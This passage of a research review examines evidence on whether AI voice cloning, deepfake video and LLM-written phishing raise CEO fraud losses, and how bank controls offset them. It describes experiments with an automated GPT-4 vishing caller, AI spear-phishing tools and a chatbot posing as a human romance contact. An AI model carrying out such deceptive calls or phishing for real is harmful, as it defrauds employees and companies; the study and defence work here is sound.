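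Neither test closely resembles a call from the boss. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners classified longer clips more accurately. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. The study can't show whether an accountant who has worked with a chief executive for ten years is more likely to notice an odd rhythm or unusual phrase, or to hear a familiar voice and stop listening critically.

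Even moderately accurate listeners could not reliably screen calls for cloned voices. If an employee judged voices as accurately as the listeners in the study and took 1,000 calls, one of which was a clone, they would have a 61% chance of catching the clone but would also wrongly suspect about 326 genuine callers.

Earlier studies reported higher accuracy, between 70% and 80%, but Barrington and colleagues point out that those studies didn't use the best commercial cloning tools. More recent work is less encouraging. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners were consistently biased towards labelling clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't help them identify it. Abertay University's *Research underpins need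 for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that warnings made people less likely to mistake Scottish-sounding AI voices for real ones, but no better overall at telling the two apart. This caution could still prevent fraud if it leads an employee to check the request.

### Why one study found accuracy of only 37.5%

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people in the United States with 16 clips of the opening lines of telephone scams, instead of neutral sentences. Two men recorded half of the clips, and two stock AI voices read the same scripts for the other half. The AI voices were not clones of anyone, so the study tested whether a caller sounded human, not whether the caller sounded like a particular person.

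The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which the paper describes as below the 50% chance level. But the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong. The published results for the individual clips imply that between 11% and 21% of answers were "unsure". Someone who gave that many and guessed the rest would score about 40% to 44%. The listeners did slightly worse than that, but with only 22 people the difference means little. A separate measure of how well they told the two kinds of voice apart, regardless of which answer they favoured, was close to zero, so they were probably guessing.

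Many listeners treated pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. They also tended to label flat, unemotional voices as AI, including some of the human recordings. More people chose "human" than "AI" for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human ones. The human clips came from only two men, so some of this confusion may reflect how they read.

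A high detection rate can be just as misleading. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment in which people identified 70.3% of AI callers as AI, but recognised human callers as human in only 24% to 46% of cases, depending on the recording. People suspected most callers of being AI, which produces a high detection rate without much ability to tell AI callers from human ones.

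### Synthetic faces

Results for video vary more than those for voices. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling real videos of someone talking from fake ones, but could tell real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. The higher score may be because viewers usually know a politician's face, voice and opinions. If so, employees might also do better with a chief executive they know well than with a stranger.

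In the study of political speeches, people were less accurate when they had only the audio. A video call may therefore look more convincing than a phone call but also give the target more chances to notice a mistake. Bhatti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies that found human detection of deepfakes inconsistent and often too poor to rely on.

All these results measure accuracy. There seems to be no published experiment in which a synthetic face asks people for money or information and the researchers record whether they comply. The evidence that fake video persuades employees to pay still comes from cases such as Arup.

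### ViKing, an automated caller

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) measured what people did when called by ViKing, a system the team built to make telephone calls without a human operator. Software transcribes what the target says, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. ViKing used stock voices and didn't imitate anyone the participants knew.

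The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each played a secretary at an invented company and had a page of information about it. They then took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers asked for harmless information. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious.

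Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) disclosed the sensitive information, but the rate depended heavily on their instructions. The figures for the two middle groups below are calculated from the paper's list of failed attempts.

| What the participants' instructions said | People | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 60 | 46 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 60 | 35 (58%) |
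| Also, examples of confidential information | 60 | 23 (38%) |
| Also, the company has suffered telephone attacks and employees must protect its information | 60 | 20 (33%) |

The researchers recruited these groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Such differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 77% to 33%.

Compliance also varied with the type of information requested. About 61% of those asked for the chief executive's number gave it, compared with 50% for the social security number and 44% for the password. The password figure was lower partly because ViKing sometimes interrupted people who were spelling out a password.

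These rates probably overstate compliance in a real company. The participants' task was to help callers, and they faced no consequences for giving away an invented password, whereas a real secretary risks a reprimand or worse. The participants had also agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and 781 of the 1,099 people who opened the study left without submitting anything. Many of those who left may have been holding a place while they did other paid work, but those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative.

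However, ViKing was a clumsy caller by current standards. It often paused for about two seconds before replying, talked over people, and once introduced itself by the name of the person it was calling. A newer system would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but this experiment doesn't show how much that would raise compliance.

Of the 116 participants who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. In a real company, that response could bring in a colleague who knows the supposed caller.

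The biggest gap is the lack of a human caller for comparison. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that one would have strengthened their results, but say they couldn't spare people to make hundreds of calls. The 77% is therefore a compliance rate, and can't show whether ViKing persuaded more people than a human caller would have. Bullée's student callers achieved 46%, but that isn't a fair baseline for ViKing because they called real employees at work and made a different request.

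### People who recognised the AI and complied anyway

After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers had been AI. About 82% (197 people) then said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. This group must include at least 81 of the 124 participants who disclosed information.

Some of those 81 may have recognised the AI only on a later call, after disclosing the information. Others may have claimed to have known because the answer seemed obvious once they heard it. Even so, many participants were apparently willing to give sensitive information to a caller they believed was software.

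Recognising that a voice is synthetic may matter more in CEO fraud than it did in the ViKing experiment. ViKing's callers claimed to be from technical support, the personnel department or a partner company. An employee might accept an automated call from technical support, and some of Bhatti's listeners labelled voices as AI because they expected banks to use automated callers. But an employee who realises that the chief executive's voice is synthetic has a strong reason to refuse.

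Participants who found ViKing's voice more realistic were slightly more likely to have disclosed information (correlation 0.195). But they rated the voice afterwards, and having cooperated may have led some of them to rate it as more realistic. To find out whether realism causes compliance, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to hear more or less realistic voices.

### Experiments that compare voices

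One older experiment did assign voices at random, and it tested employees who didn't know they were in a study. In 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made automated calls to 3,000 Arizona State University staff, asking them to key in the last four digits of their social security number (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). To protect the staff, the system recorded only whether they pressed a key. The researchers counted people as possibly tricked if they entered something and didn't later say they had disbelieved the call.

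Two groups of 300 people heard the same threat of a tax lawsuit in a male American voice. The synthetic voice possibly tricked two people (0.7%) and the recorded human voice possibly tricked six (2%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In another group of 300, a synthetic female voice possibly tricked ten people. Changing the synthetic voice's apparent sex therefore made at least as much difference as replacing it with a human voice, but the difference between the two synthetic voices was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

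So few people were tricked that the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed about 2,300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Most calls also reached voicemail, so the rates among people who heard the message would be higher.

The caller's story had a clearer effect. Calls about pay or a bonus from the university possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with three of 600 for calls that claimed to come from the tax authority. The two sets of calls also showed different area codes, which may explain part of the gap. When both stories used a local area code and a male synthetic voice, the rates were 21 of 300 for a warning about withheld pay and six of 300 for a tax lawsuit, so the story that fitted the employee's workplace was about three and a half times as effective, even with a robotic voice.

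The synthetic voice in 2017 was far less natural than current ones, and it didn't copy anyone's voice. The message was also fixed, so it couldn't respond to an employee's doubts. The experiment is better evidence about how employees behave than about modern cloning.

Heiding and colleagues tested much newer voices, from six AI systems, on 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, and some of the recordings used human voices. On average, 16.5% said they would or might comply. That figure includes people who answered "unsure", so fewer clearly intended to comply.

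The highest rate, about 36%, came from a cloned voice in a story about a sister in distress. This is weak evidence for cloning, because the story was also more emotional than the others. The participants heard ready-made recordings, so the "sister" was a stranger to them. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, and a human voice in a story about a grandmother and the police reached 24.1%. If the 37 versions of the experiment had about 110 participants each, the margin of error for the cloned voice's rate would be roughly nine percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from the rate for the human donation request even if the two stories had been the same.

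Some AI voices, especially one from the company Sesame, were rated about as highly as human voices, and occasionally slightly higher. This suggests that a generic AI caller can sound about as persuasive as a person reading the same script. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller. But participants reported both themselves, so both answers may partly reflect how tempted they felt to comply.

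People also might not do what they said they would. The employees in Bullée's experiments predicted their own behaviour poorly, and Heiding's participants may likewise have underestimated how they would react to a live caller.

### The closest test of a familiar voice

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested cloned voices that the targets knew, using seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers concluded that the combination of a familiar voice and a trusted number was highly persuasive and led people to follow through on the request.

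The study examined how people experienced such calls, so it had only 14 participants and no comparison with a stranger's voice. The familiar voice always came from a trusted number, so either the voice or the number could have persuaded the target. In Tu's experiment, 31 of 300 people were possibly tricked when the phone displayed a plausible department name, compared with 21 of 300 when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

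The participants thought this kind of call would work best in a family emergency. They may be slower to obey a manager who wants a bank transfer than to help a relative who seems to be hurt. The only immediate defence they could think of was a codeword shared among family or friends, which would work much like the Ferrari executive's question about a book.

### Cheaper calls

The evidence that AI makes telephone fraud cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it makes a call more persuasive. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that a ViKing call cost about 39 cents to run. They divided that by each group's success rate to get $0.50 per disclosure from unwarned participants and $1.16 from the most strongly warned.

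Heiding and colleagues likewise conclude that the main risk today comes from automation, not from unusually persuasive AI. They estimate that telephone scams with human callers on American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. But many fraudulent call centres pay lower wages, so the real saving from automation is probably smaller. The profit estimates also exclude about $16,000 in development costs, which would take months of continuous calling to earn back.

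Wages matter less in executive fraud, where one success can bring in a large sum. The FBI's mean BEC loss of $123,000 would pay human callers for many hours of work. Automation could still help a gang reach thousands of smaller companies that wouldn't otherwise be worth the effort. In the loss chain, that would raise the number of attempts without changing the compliance rate.

### From "people can't tell" to "people will pay"

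Detection results often serve as evidence of fraud risk. For example, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) cites Barrington's results and argues that organisations can no longer assume that a familiar voice on a call is genuine. That is a good reason to check important requests through another channel, even if very few employees would pay a fraudulent caller. But detection results alone don't show that cloned voices increase losses.

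| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People often can't tell a clone from a real voice | Good for short clips of strangers | Longer conversations with a live clone |
| Employees won't notice a clone of their own chief executive | Seven calls between relatives or friends | Any test at work |
| Employees who don't notice will believe the caller | Individual fraud cases | A test in which the caller must also know what the executive knows |
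| Employees who believe the caller will pay | Individual fraud cases | The share who refuse or check first |
| Fewer would pay an impostor without a clone | None from a direct comparison | The same payment request from a mimic, a stranger or an email |

Research on AI risk depends most on how much more often people comply with a clone than with an ordinary impostor. Detection tests can't measure this because they don't include an ordinary impostor. Suppose half of a company's employees would accept a human impostor as the chief executive, perhaps because they hardly know the executive's voice, and 4% of those who accept the caller pay. The compliance rate is then 2%. If everyone accepted a perfect clone and still 4% of them paid, the rate would rise to 4%.

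In this example, even a perfect clone could at most double compliance. If 80% of employees would have believed the human impostor, a perfect clone could raise compliance by only a quarter. If only 5% would have believed the impostor, because employees speak to the chief executive every day, compliance could rise twentyfold. These limits assume that nobody pays a caller they don't believe, and that people convinced only by the clone are as likely to pay as those the human impostor would also have convinced.

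How much cloning helps an attacker therefore depends on how well the target knows the person being impersonated, as the Fideuram case also suggests. An experiment could test this by calling employees who know the executive well and employees who don't, and randomly assigning people within each group to hear either a clone or a human mimic.

Such an experiment would also need a realistic payment request. Nearly all the compliance rates here come from requests for information or hypothetical questions, and people may treat a password or four digits differently from a transfer of €300,000. A company could have callers ask for a payment and stop the test before any money moved. That would show how many employees begin the transfer, and whether those who hear a clone are less likely to call back to check.

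## Does AI-written text make fraud more successful or only cheaper?

AI-written phishing emails that mention the target's own work get more clicks than generic ones. AI emails did as well as emails written by a skilled person in one small experiment and much worse in a larger one. The evidence that AI makes tailored messages cheaper is stronger, but cheaper messages increase losses only if the cost of writing was limiting how much fraud criminals committed.

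### A large gain or none, depending on the baseline

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 people and recorded who clicked a link. They recruited participants mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned them to receive one of four kinds of email. The generic email was ordinary spam, edited until it got past email filters. For the automated emails, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and used it to write a message. For the fourth group, the researchers could correct the tool's work.

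The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The uplift from full automation is about 4.7 if the baseline is the generic email and 1.0 if it is the experts' email. The right baseline is whatever the criminals would have sent without AI. A gang that used to send everyone the same spam might get several times as many clicks, while one that already tailored its emails would save time but gain no clicks.

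Even the tie in click rates between the AI and expert emails is uncertain, because each group had about 25 people. The true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from 28 percentage points below the experts' rate to 27 points above it.

The experts' email was also a limited test of what a person can do, because everyone in that group received the same invitation to apply for a research post, while the AI wrote to each person about their own work. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, also reports that a formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and that 72% of those got a click. That leaves about five clicks from the 13 emails that appeared as intended, or 38%. The AI emails had a higher click rate, but 13 emails are too few to establish a difference.

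All four rates may be higher than an ordinary office would see, because participants had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and were expecting something similar. But only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their $5 reward within a week, and some of the others may never have opened the email, which would have lowered the rates.

### A field experiment on 7,741 university employees

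*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, run as part of a German university's phishing training. A senior researcher spent seven minutes tailoring each of 100 emails by hand, using the same kind of public information as the AI.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
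| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the tailored AI emails because it divides by the number sent. It concludes that AI tailoring nearly triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to employees about whom a web search found nothing, and those employees clicked less often. Among employees with public information, about 7% clicked the generic AI email and 5% the generic human one. AI tailoring multiplied those rates by about 1.5 to 2.1. This estimate is rough because each generic email went to only 300 such employees.

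The hand-tailored emails got more than twice as many clicks as the AI-written ones. The confidence interval for the hand-tailored emails' click rate runs from about 17% to 34%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, one phishing expert wrote all the hand-tailored emails, and a typical fraudster might do worse.

More public information didn't make the AI emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the tailored emails, barely more than the 5% to 6% of generic emails they clicked. Employees with shorter profiles clicked about 12% of the tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, which left fewer concrete details in the email.

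A criminal could probably do better than 10.4% today. The researchers used small models that ran on a single graphics card, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief trial. They also had to warn employees about the exercise beforehand.

Other experiments don't show AI beating skilled writers either. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), with 112 participants, GPT-4 emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%, according to Czybik and colleagues. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI and human emails sent to about 9,000 university employees. Like CEO fraud emails, these appeared to come from inside the employees' own organisation. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the result as a tie between the AI and professional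 communicators.

### Intentions and suspicion are weaker evidence than clicks

Some researchers ask people what they would do instead of deceiving them. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed each of 25 people 12 text messages tailored to them. Participants ranked the messages and marked how far down the ranking they would click. They said they would click 28% of the messages written by GPT-4 and 21% of those written by students. The difference could easily be due to chance. The students were also novices working against the clock, so they are a weaker baseline than the experts in the email experiments. Messages about the person's job did better than those about hobbies or social media posts.

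Job details also mattered in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 180 American workers. GPT-4o wrote phishing emails using increasing amounts of information about each participant. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the model had only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it also had their name, job, responsibilities, a colleague's name and a shared project. The survey had no human-written emails for comparison, so it measures the effect of extra information and not of AI.

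The added details sometimes backfired. About a third of participants' comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email asked for lesson plans from someone who didn't write any. Participants also complained that a real request would have come by telephone or workplace chat. Someone impersonating a chief executive faces the same risk, because they can know the right name without knowing how the executive normally asks for a payment.

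Across all four levels, participants said they would open the link 37% of the time, even though the survey had told them the emails were simulated phishing. The real click rate for the tailored AI emails in Germany was about 10%. The populations and emails differed, but the gap is a reason not to use stated intentions to predict behaviour.

Suspicion ratings are an even less direct measure of whether a victim would pay. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five language models to write nearly 18,000 emails based on the Instagram posts of 200 people. They showed a sample to paid raters and sent none to the 200 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave the AI emails an average suspicion score of 2.75, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails.

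The real phishing emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already caught them, and the most convincing human-written ones may never have been reported. The 70 raters also judged messages meant for strangers, so they couldn't notice wrong details. They found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than genuine business emails from the archive of the defunct energy company Enron. The study shows that AI can write plausible emails from social media posts, but not that it does so better than a person with the same posts.

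Tailoring phishing messages to their targets worked long before language models. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older experiment in which using information from social networks raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

Even after a real click, several more steps must happen before any money is lost. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* points out that modern security often prevents a click alone from compromising a computer. CEO fraud may not involve a link, because the impostor needs the target to reply and then transfer money. None of these experiments measured replies or transfers.

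### Conversations that last for days

A fraudster who gets a reply has to keep the target talking. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human operators over a week of WhatsApp messages. They based the experiment on romance-baiting, in which criminals build a relationship with a victim before promoting a fake investment.

The 22 people who completed the study each chatted with two partners and believed that both were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added typing delays and small mistakes to seem human. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human operators' request.

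This is the strongest result here in favour of AI persuasion, because it records an action and includes human operators, but the sample is tiny. Everyone dealt with both partners, so an exact test of the gap gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both. The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle app.

The human baseline was probably also low, since the operators lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. The AI also had more opportunity to build trust. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as attentive and a good listener. This advantage would help a criminal, but it may come more from constant availability than from better wording.

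CEO fraud relies less on this kind of relationship, since the impostor uses the authority of someone the employee already answers to. Some cases last for days or weeks, as at Pathé, and a model that replied promptly and remembered earlier messages could help the impostor in those. But testing whether a volunteer will install a free app doesn't show whether such a model would persuade an employee to send €300,000.

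### What a tailored message costs

Working by hand, Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes on each of four targets, including 23 minutes of research. Their automated tool did the same job for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues allowed only seven minutes by hand, while their system took 45 seconds of computing time and cost about three cents. Humans also checked the German emails before sending them. A careful criminal might do the same, which would add to the cost.

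These figures don't account for how well the emails worked. In the German experiment, AI cost about 30 cents per click, while the researcher spent about 29 minutes per click. Using the wages in Heiding and colleagues' economic model, that time would cost about $1 at the average global wage and $17 at the average American wage. AI was therefore cheaper per click, even though the researcher's emails worked better.

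A gang with a short list of valuable targets could have made more money from emails written by hand than from AI-written ones, even though each click cost more. At American wages, writing by hand costs about $4 more per email and brings in about 14 more clicks per 100 emails, so it pays off if a click is worth more than about $29. If one click in 1,000 led to the FBI's mean BEC loss of $123,000, a click would be worth $123. AI would have been more useful for a long list of small companies that didn't justify seven minutes of writing each. A newer model that matched the human click rate would remove this trade-off.

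Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they model a different crime from executive fraud. They assume that a successful attack brings in $136. They also assume that clicks lead to money as often as they lead to sales in legitimate online marketing, which is between 0.6% and 7.9% of the time, and they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money.

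The model also counts 30 minutes of labour for every expert email, although in the experiment one email went to the whole group. Spreading those 30 minutes over the 24 recipients changes the experts' result, at American wages and a 2.35% conversion rate, from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48, compared with $66 for the AI. Most of the AI's apparent advantage therefore comes from assuming that a person must write a new email for each target. That assumption is realistic for finance directors at different companies, but less so for a group of students.

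Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool costs about $16,000, which an attacker would recover after emailing between roughly 2,800 and 46,000 people, depending on how often clicks lead to money. They say the profits may shrink as people adapt.

### When cheaper attempts raise total losses

Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* argues that full automation makes tailored emails as cheap as mass spam. Gangs could then send more tailored emails, but losses would rise only if the extra emails reached new people who could pay and the gangs could collect the money.

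The cost of writing emails was probably not the main limit on simple CEO fraud. If Agari's 2018 figures are even roughly right, a short probe already earned far more than it cost to send, so gangs had good reason to send more. Something else must have limited them, such as filters, a shortage of suitable targets or the work of handling replies and payments. AI helps most where the fraud needs research, fluent writing in a foreign language or a long exchange of messages.

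Filters can offset part of an increase in email volume, but their quality varies widely. The German university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails. In a separate test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI emails from their experiment, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude caught about 97% of phishing emails overall. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable in most offices.

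If a filter stopped 97% of a gang's emails, the gang would have to send about 33 to get one through, which would cost less than $2 at three or four cents each. The number of targets limits the gang more than the cost does, because few people at a company can order a large transfer. If the gang sent all 33 emails to the same accountant, the 32 blocked ones would also alert the company's security staff.

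If several gangs use the same tools, an accountant may receive ten requests from fake chief executives in a month and start checking all of them, so the compliance rate would fall as the number of attempts rose. At the German university, a generic email modelled on earlier exercises had a click rate of 4.1%, down from 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises from previous years. Employees may have learned from those exercises, although staff absences could also explain the drop.

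Criminals have a similar limit on how many conversations they can manage. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, mostly by following scripts. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. But none described a fully automated scam, and trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model, which may be true even where AI is cheaper than ordinary office staff.

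The remaining 13% of the staff included senior people who persuaded victims to pay, managed the fake investment sites and laundered the money. Insiders considered this work too important to hand over to AI. A gang with only enough bank accounts to launder ten payments a month can't collect a hundred, however many employees agree to pay. But it could choose the ten largest, so cheaper messages might raise the average amount stolen without increasing the number of successful frauds.

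If laundering doesn't limit the amount of fraud and AI mainly makes it practical to target smaller companies, the number of cases should rise while the average loss falls. American BEC followed that pattern in 2025, when complaints rose by 16% and the mean loss fell from about $129,000 to $123,000. But more fraud against home buyers could have produced the same figures, and in Britain the number of CEO fraud cases fell.

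## How far do payment controls cancel the effect of a better impersonation?

In the loss chain, most payment controls lower the share of payments that clear but don't change the compliance rate. A recall, in which the victim's bank asks the receiving bank to return the money, comes later and lowers the share of the money that victims never recover.

### Which controls depend on a voice or face

A cloned voice weakens a control only if the control depends on someone recognising the executive. Most of the standard ones don't.

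| Control | When it acts | Does it depend on a voice or face? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Before payment | No, the number identifies the person | Staff skip it, or call a number the criminal gave them |
| Approval by two people | Before payment | Yes, if both rely on the same call | Both believe the same impostor |
| Confirming new bank details with the supplier | Before payment | No, if staff use contact details already on file | A criminal controls the supplier's mailbox |
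| Matching the account name to the number | When the payer enters the details | No | The payer ignores a warning, or the name really matches |
| Delaying the payment | Between the order and its release | No | Nobody uses the time to check |
| Recall | After payment | No | The money has already moved on |

A criminal who uses a perfect clone to call an accountant still can't answer the real chief executive's phone. In the invented example, a gang reaches 500 employees and 2% comply, which results in ten payment orders. Suppose a perfect clone doubles that to twenty, and a call to the real executive always exposes the fraud. If there are no other controls, the number of those twenty payments that get through depends on how often staff make that call.

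| Orders on which staff call back | Paid to an ordinary impostor | Paid to a perfect clone | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Half | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If staff call back on 95% of orders, the clone brings the gang an average of half an extra payment instead of ten, or €25,000 instead of €500,000. The uplift ratio is still two, so an experiment that ended when the employee agreed to pay would show the same doubling regardless of how often staff call back.

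This result assumes that the clone doesn't make staff less likely to call back. Staff who check only when something seems wrong have no reason to check a convincing voice. If they call back on 95% of an ordinary impostor's orders but only 80% of a clone's, the number of payments rises from 0.5 to 4, an eightfold increase. A company can avoid this by requiring a call for every new payee or every large payment, including those the chief executive orders.

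A second approver helps less if both approvers judge the request by the voice. Suppose an ordinary impostor convinces one approver in five and a voice clone convinces two in five. If the approvers decide independently, the ordinary impostor convinces both 4% of the time and the clone 16%. The second approver reduces the clone's gain from 20 percentage points to 12, but increases its relative advantage from twofold to fourfold. If both approvers attend the same fake meeting, their decisions aren't independent, and the second may add almost no protection.

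A second check stopped the payment at the New York investment bank but not at Pathé. To show how often such checks work, companies would have to record failed fraud attempts and times when staff skipped the check.

### Matching names to accounts

There is more systematic evidence on Confirmation of Payee, a British service that compares the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if the two differ. The six largest banking groups had mostly introduced it by July 2020. It can help prevent four of the eight types of authorised push payment (APP) fraud: CEO fraud, payment redirection and the two other kinds of impersonation scam.

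The first assessment, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), found that these four types of fraud kept rising during 2020 among customers of the six groups. But late that year, the amount reaching banks with the name check fell, while the amount reaching banks without it rose. The groups introduced the check at different times, and the pandemic increased fraud generally, so a simple before-and-after comparison was impossible.

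The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimated the effect of Confirmation of Payee by comparing fraud at banks that had the check with fraud at banks that didn't.

| Change since the third quarter of 2020 | Value of relevant fraud | Number of relevant frauds |
|---|---|---|
| To the third quarter of 2021 | 10% lower | 35% lower |
| To the fourth quarter of 2021 | 17% lower | 43% lower |
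| To the first quarter of 2022 | 16% lower | 21% lower |
| To the second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

These estimates may overstate the reduction in fraud, because criminals who switched to banks without the check would widen the gap between the two groups. Suppose criminals stole £100 through banks with the check and £100 through banks without it, then moved £10 from the first group to the second. The first group would now receive £90, which is 18% less than the second group's £110, although total theft had not changed.

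The effect may have disappeared in 2022 because criminals adapted. Banks reported that some criminals persuaded victims to ignore a warning by telling them that a new account would not produce a match. Others used accounts whose names matched. The check also runs only when the payer adds a payee or changes a payee's details, so a victim who gets past the first warning sees none on later payments to that payee.

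Name matching is probably better at stopping payment redirection than CEO fraud. An employee paying a regular supplier knows what name to expect, but one funding a secret acquisition may never have heard of the recipient, so the criminal can supply the account's real name and produce a match.

The service now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. Criminals therefore have fewer unchecked British accounts to use, but the service doesn't check accounts abroad, where the money went in many of the largest executive frauds.

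### Making banks pay for fraud

The reimbursement rules of October 2024 gave British banks a stronger reason to stop fraud, because the sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that APP fraud through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

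The rules applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Its best evidence that the rules worked is that fraud fell most at the banks that stood to pay most. Among the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions, the fraud rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%. Some of this difference could have occurred without the rules, since a bank with an unusually bad year is likely to have a better year next.

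Frontier Economics concludes that the reimbursement rules caused at least part of the fall in payment fraud, but can't say how much. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the rules. Some of the fraud may have moved abroad. Personal customers' losses on international payments, which the rules don't cover, rose by an estimated £39 million between 2023 and 2025, more than half the size of the domestic fall.

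The rules also exclude larger companies, but those companies could still benefit, because a bank that closes money mules' accounts to avoid paying refunds also removes accounts that could receive money stolen from a company. One payment firm responded to the rules with new fraud-detection models, closer monitoring of incoming money and temporary holds on risky payments. It reported losses about 50% below its forecast. The firm made these changes together and compared losses with its own forecast, so the result doesn't show how much the holds achieved.

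Recalling a payment remains a weak last defence. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims after the rules took effect, and recovered nothing in 72% of cases. These were mostly frauds against individuals, and a company that notices a large theft within hours may do better.

### Do controls explain the fall in British CEO fraud?

CEO fraud cases rose from 357 in 2020 to 461 in 2021, the first full year in which the big banks checked names. Most of the later fall came in 2024 and 2025. That timing fits the reimbursement rules better than the big banks' name checks, because the final policy appeared in December 2023 and banks may have started preparing then. It also fits the extension of name checks to smaller banks in late 2023 and late 2024, which left criminals fewer banks without the checks.

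The mix of scams also suggests that controls helped. UK Finance figures show that cases of the four types that name matching can help prevent fell 55% between 2021 and 2025, from about 60,400 to 27,000. Cases of the other four types, in which victims intend to pay the criminal's account, rose 63%. But criminals may have moved to those types because they earned more for reasons unrelated to bank controls. UK Finance also credits public warnings for the fall in scams by fake police officers and bank staff.

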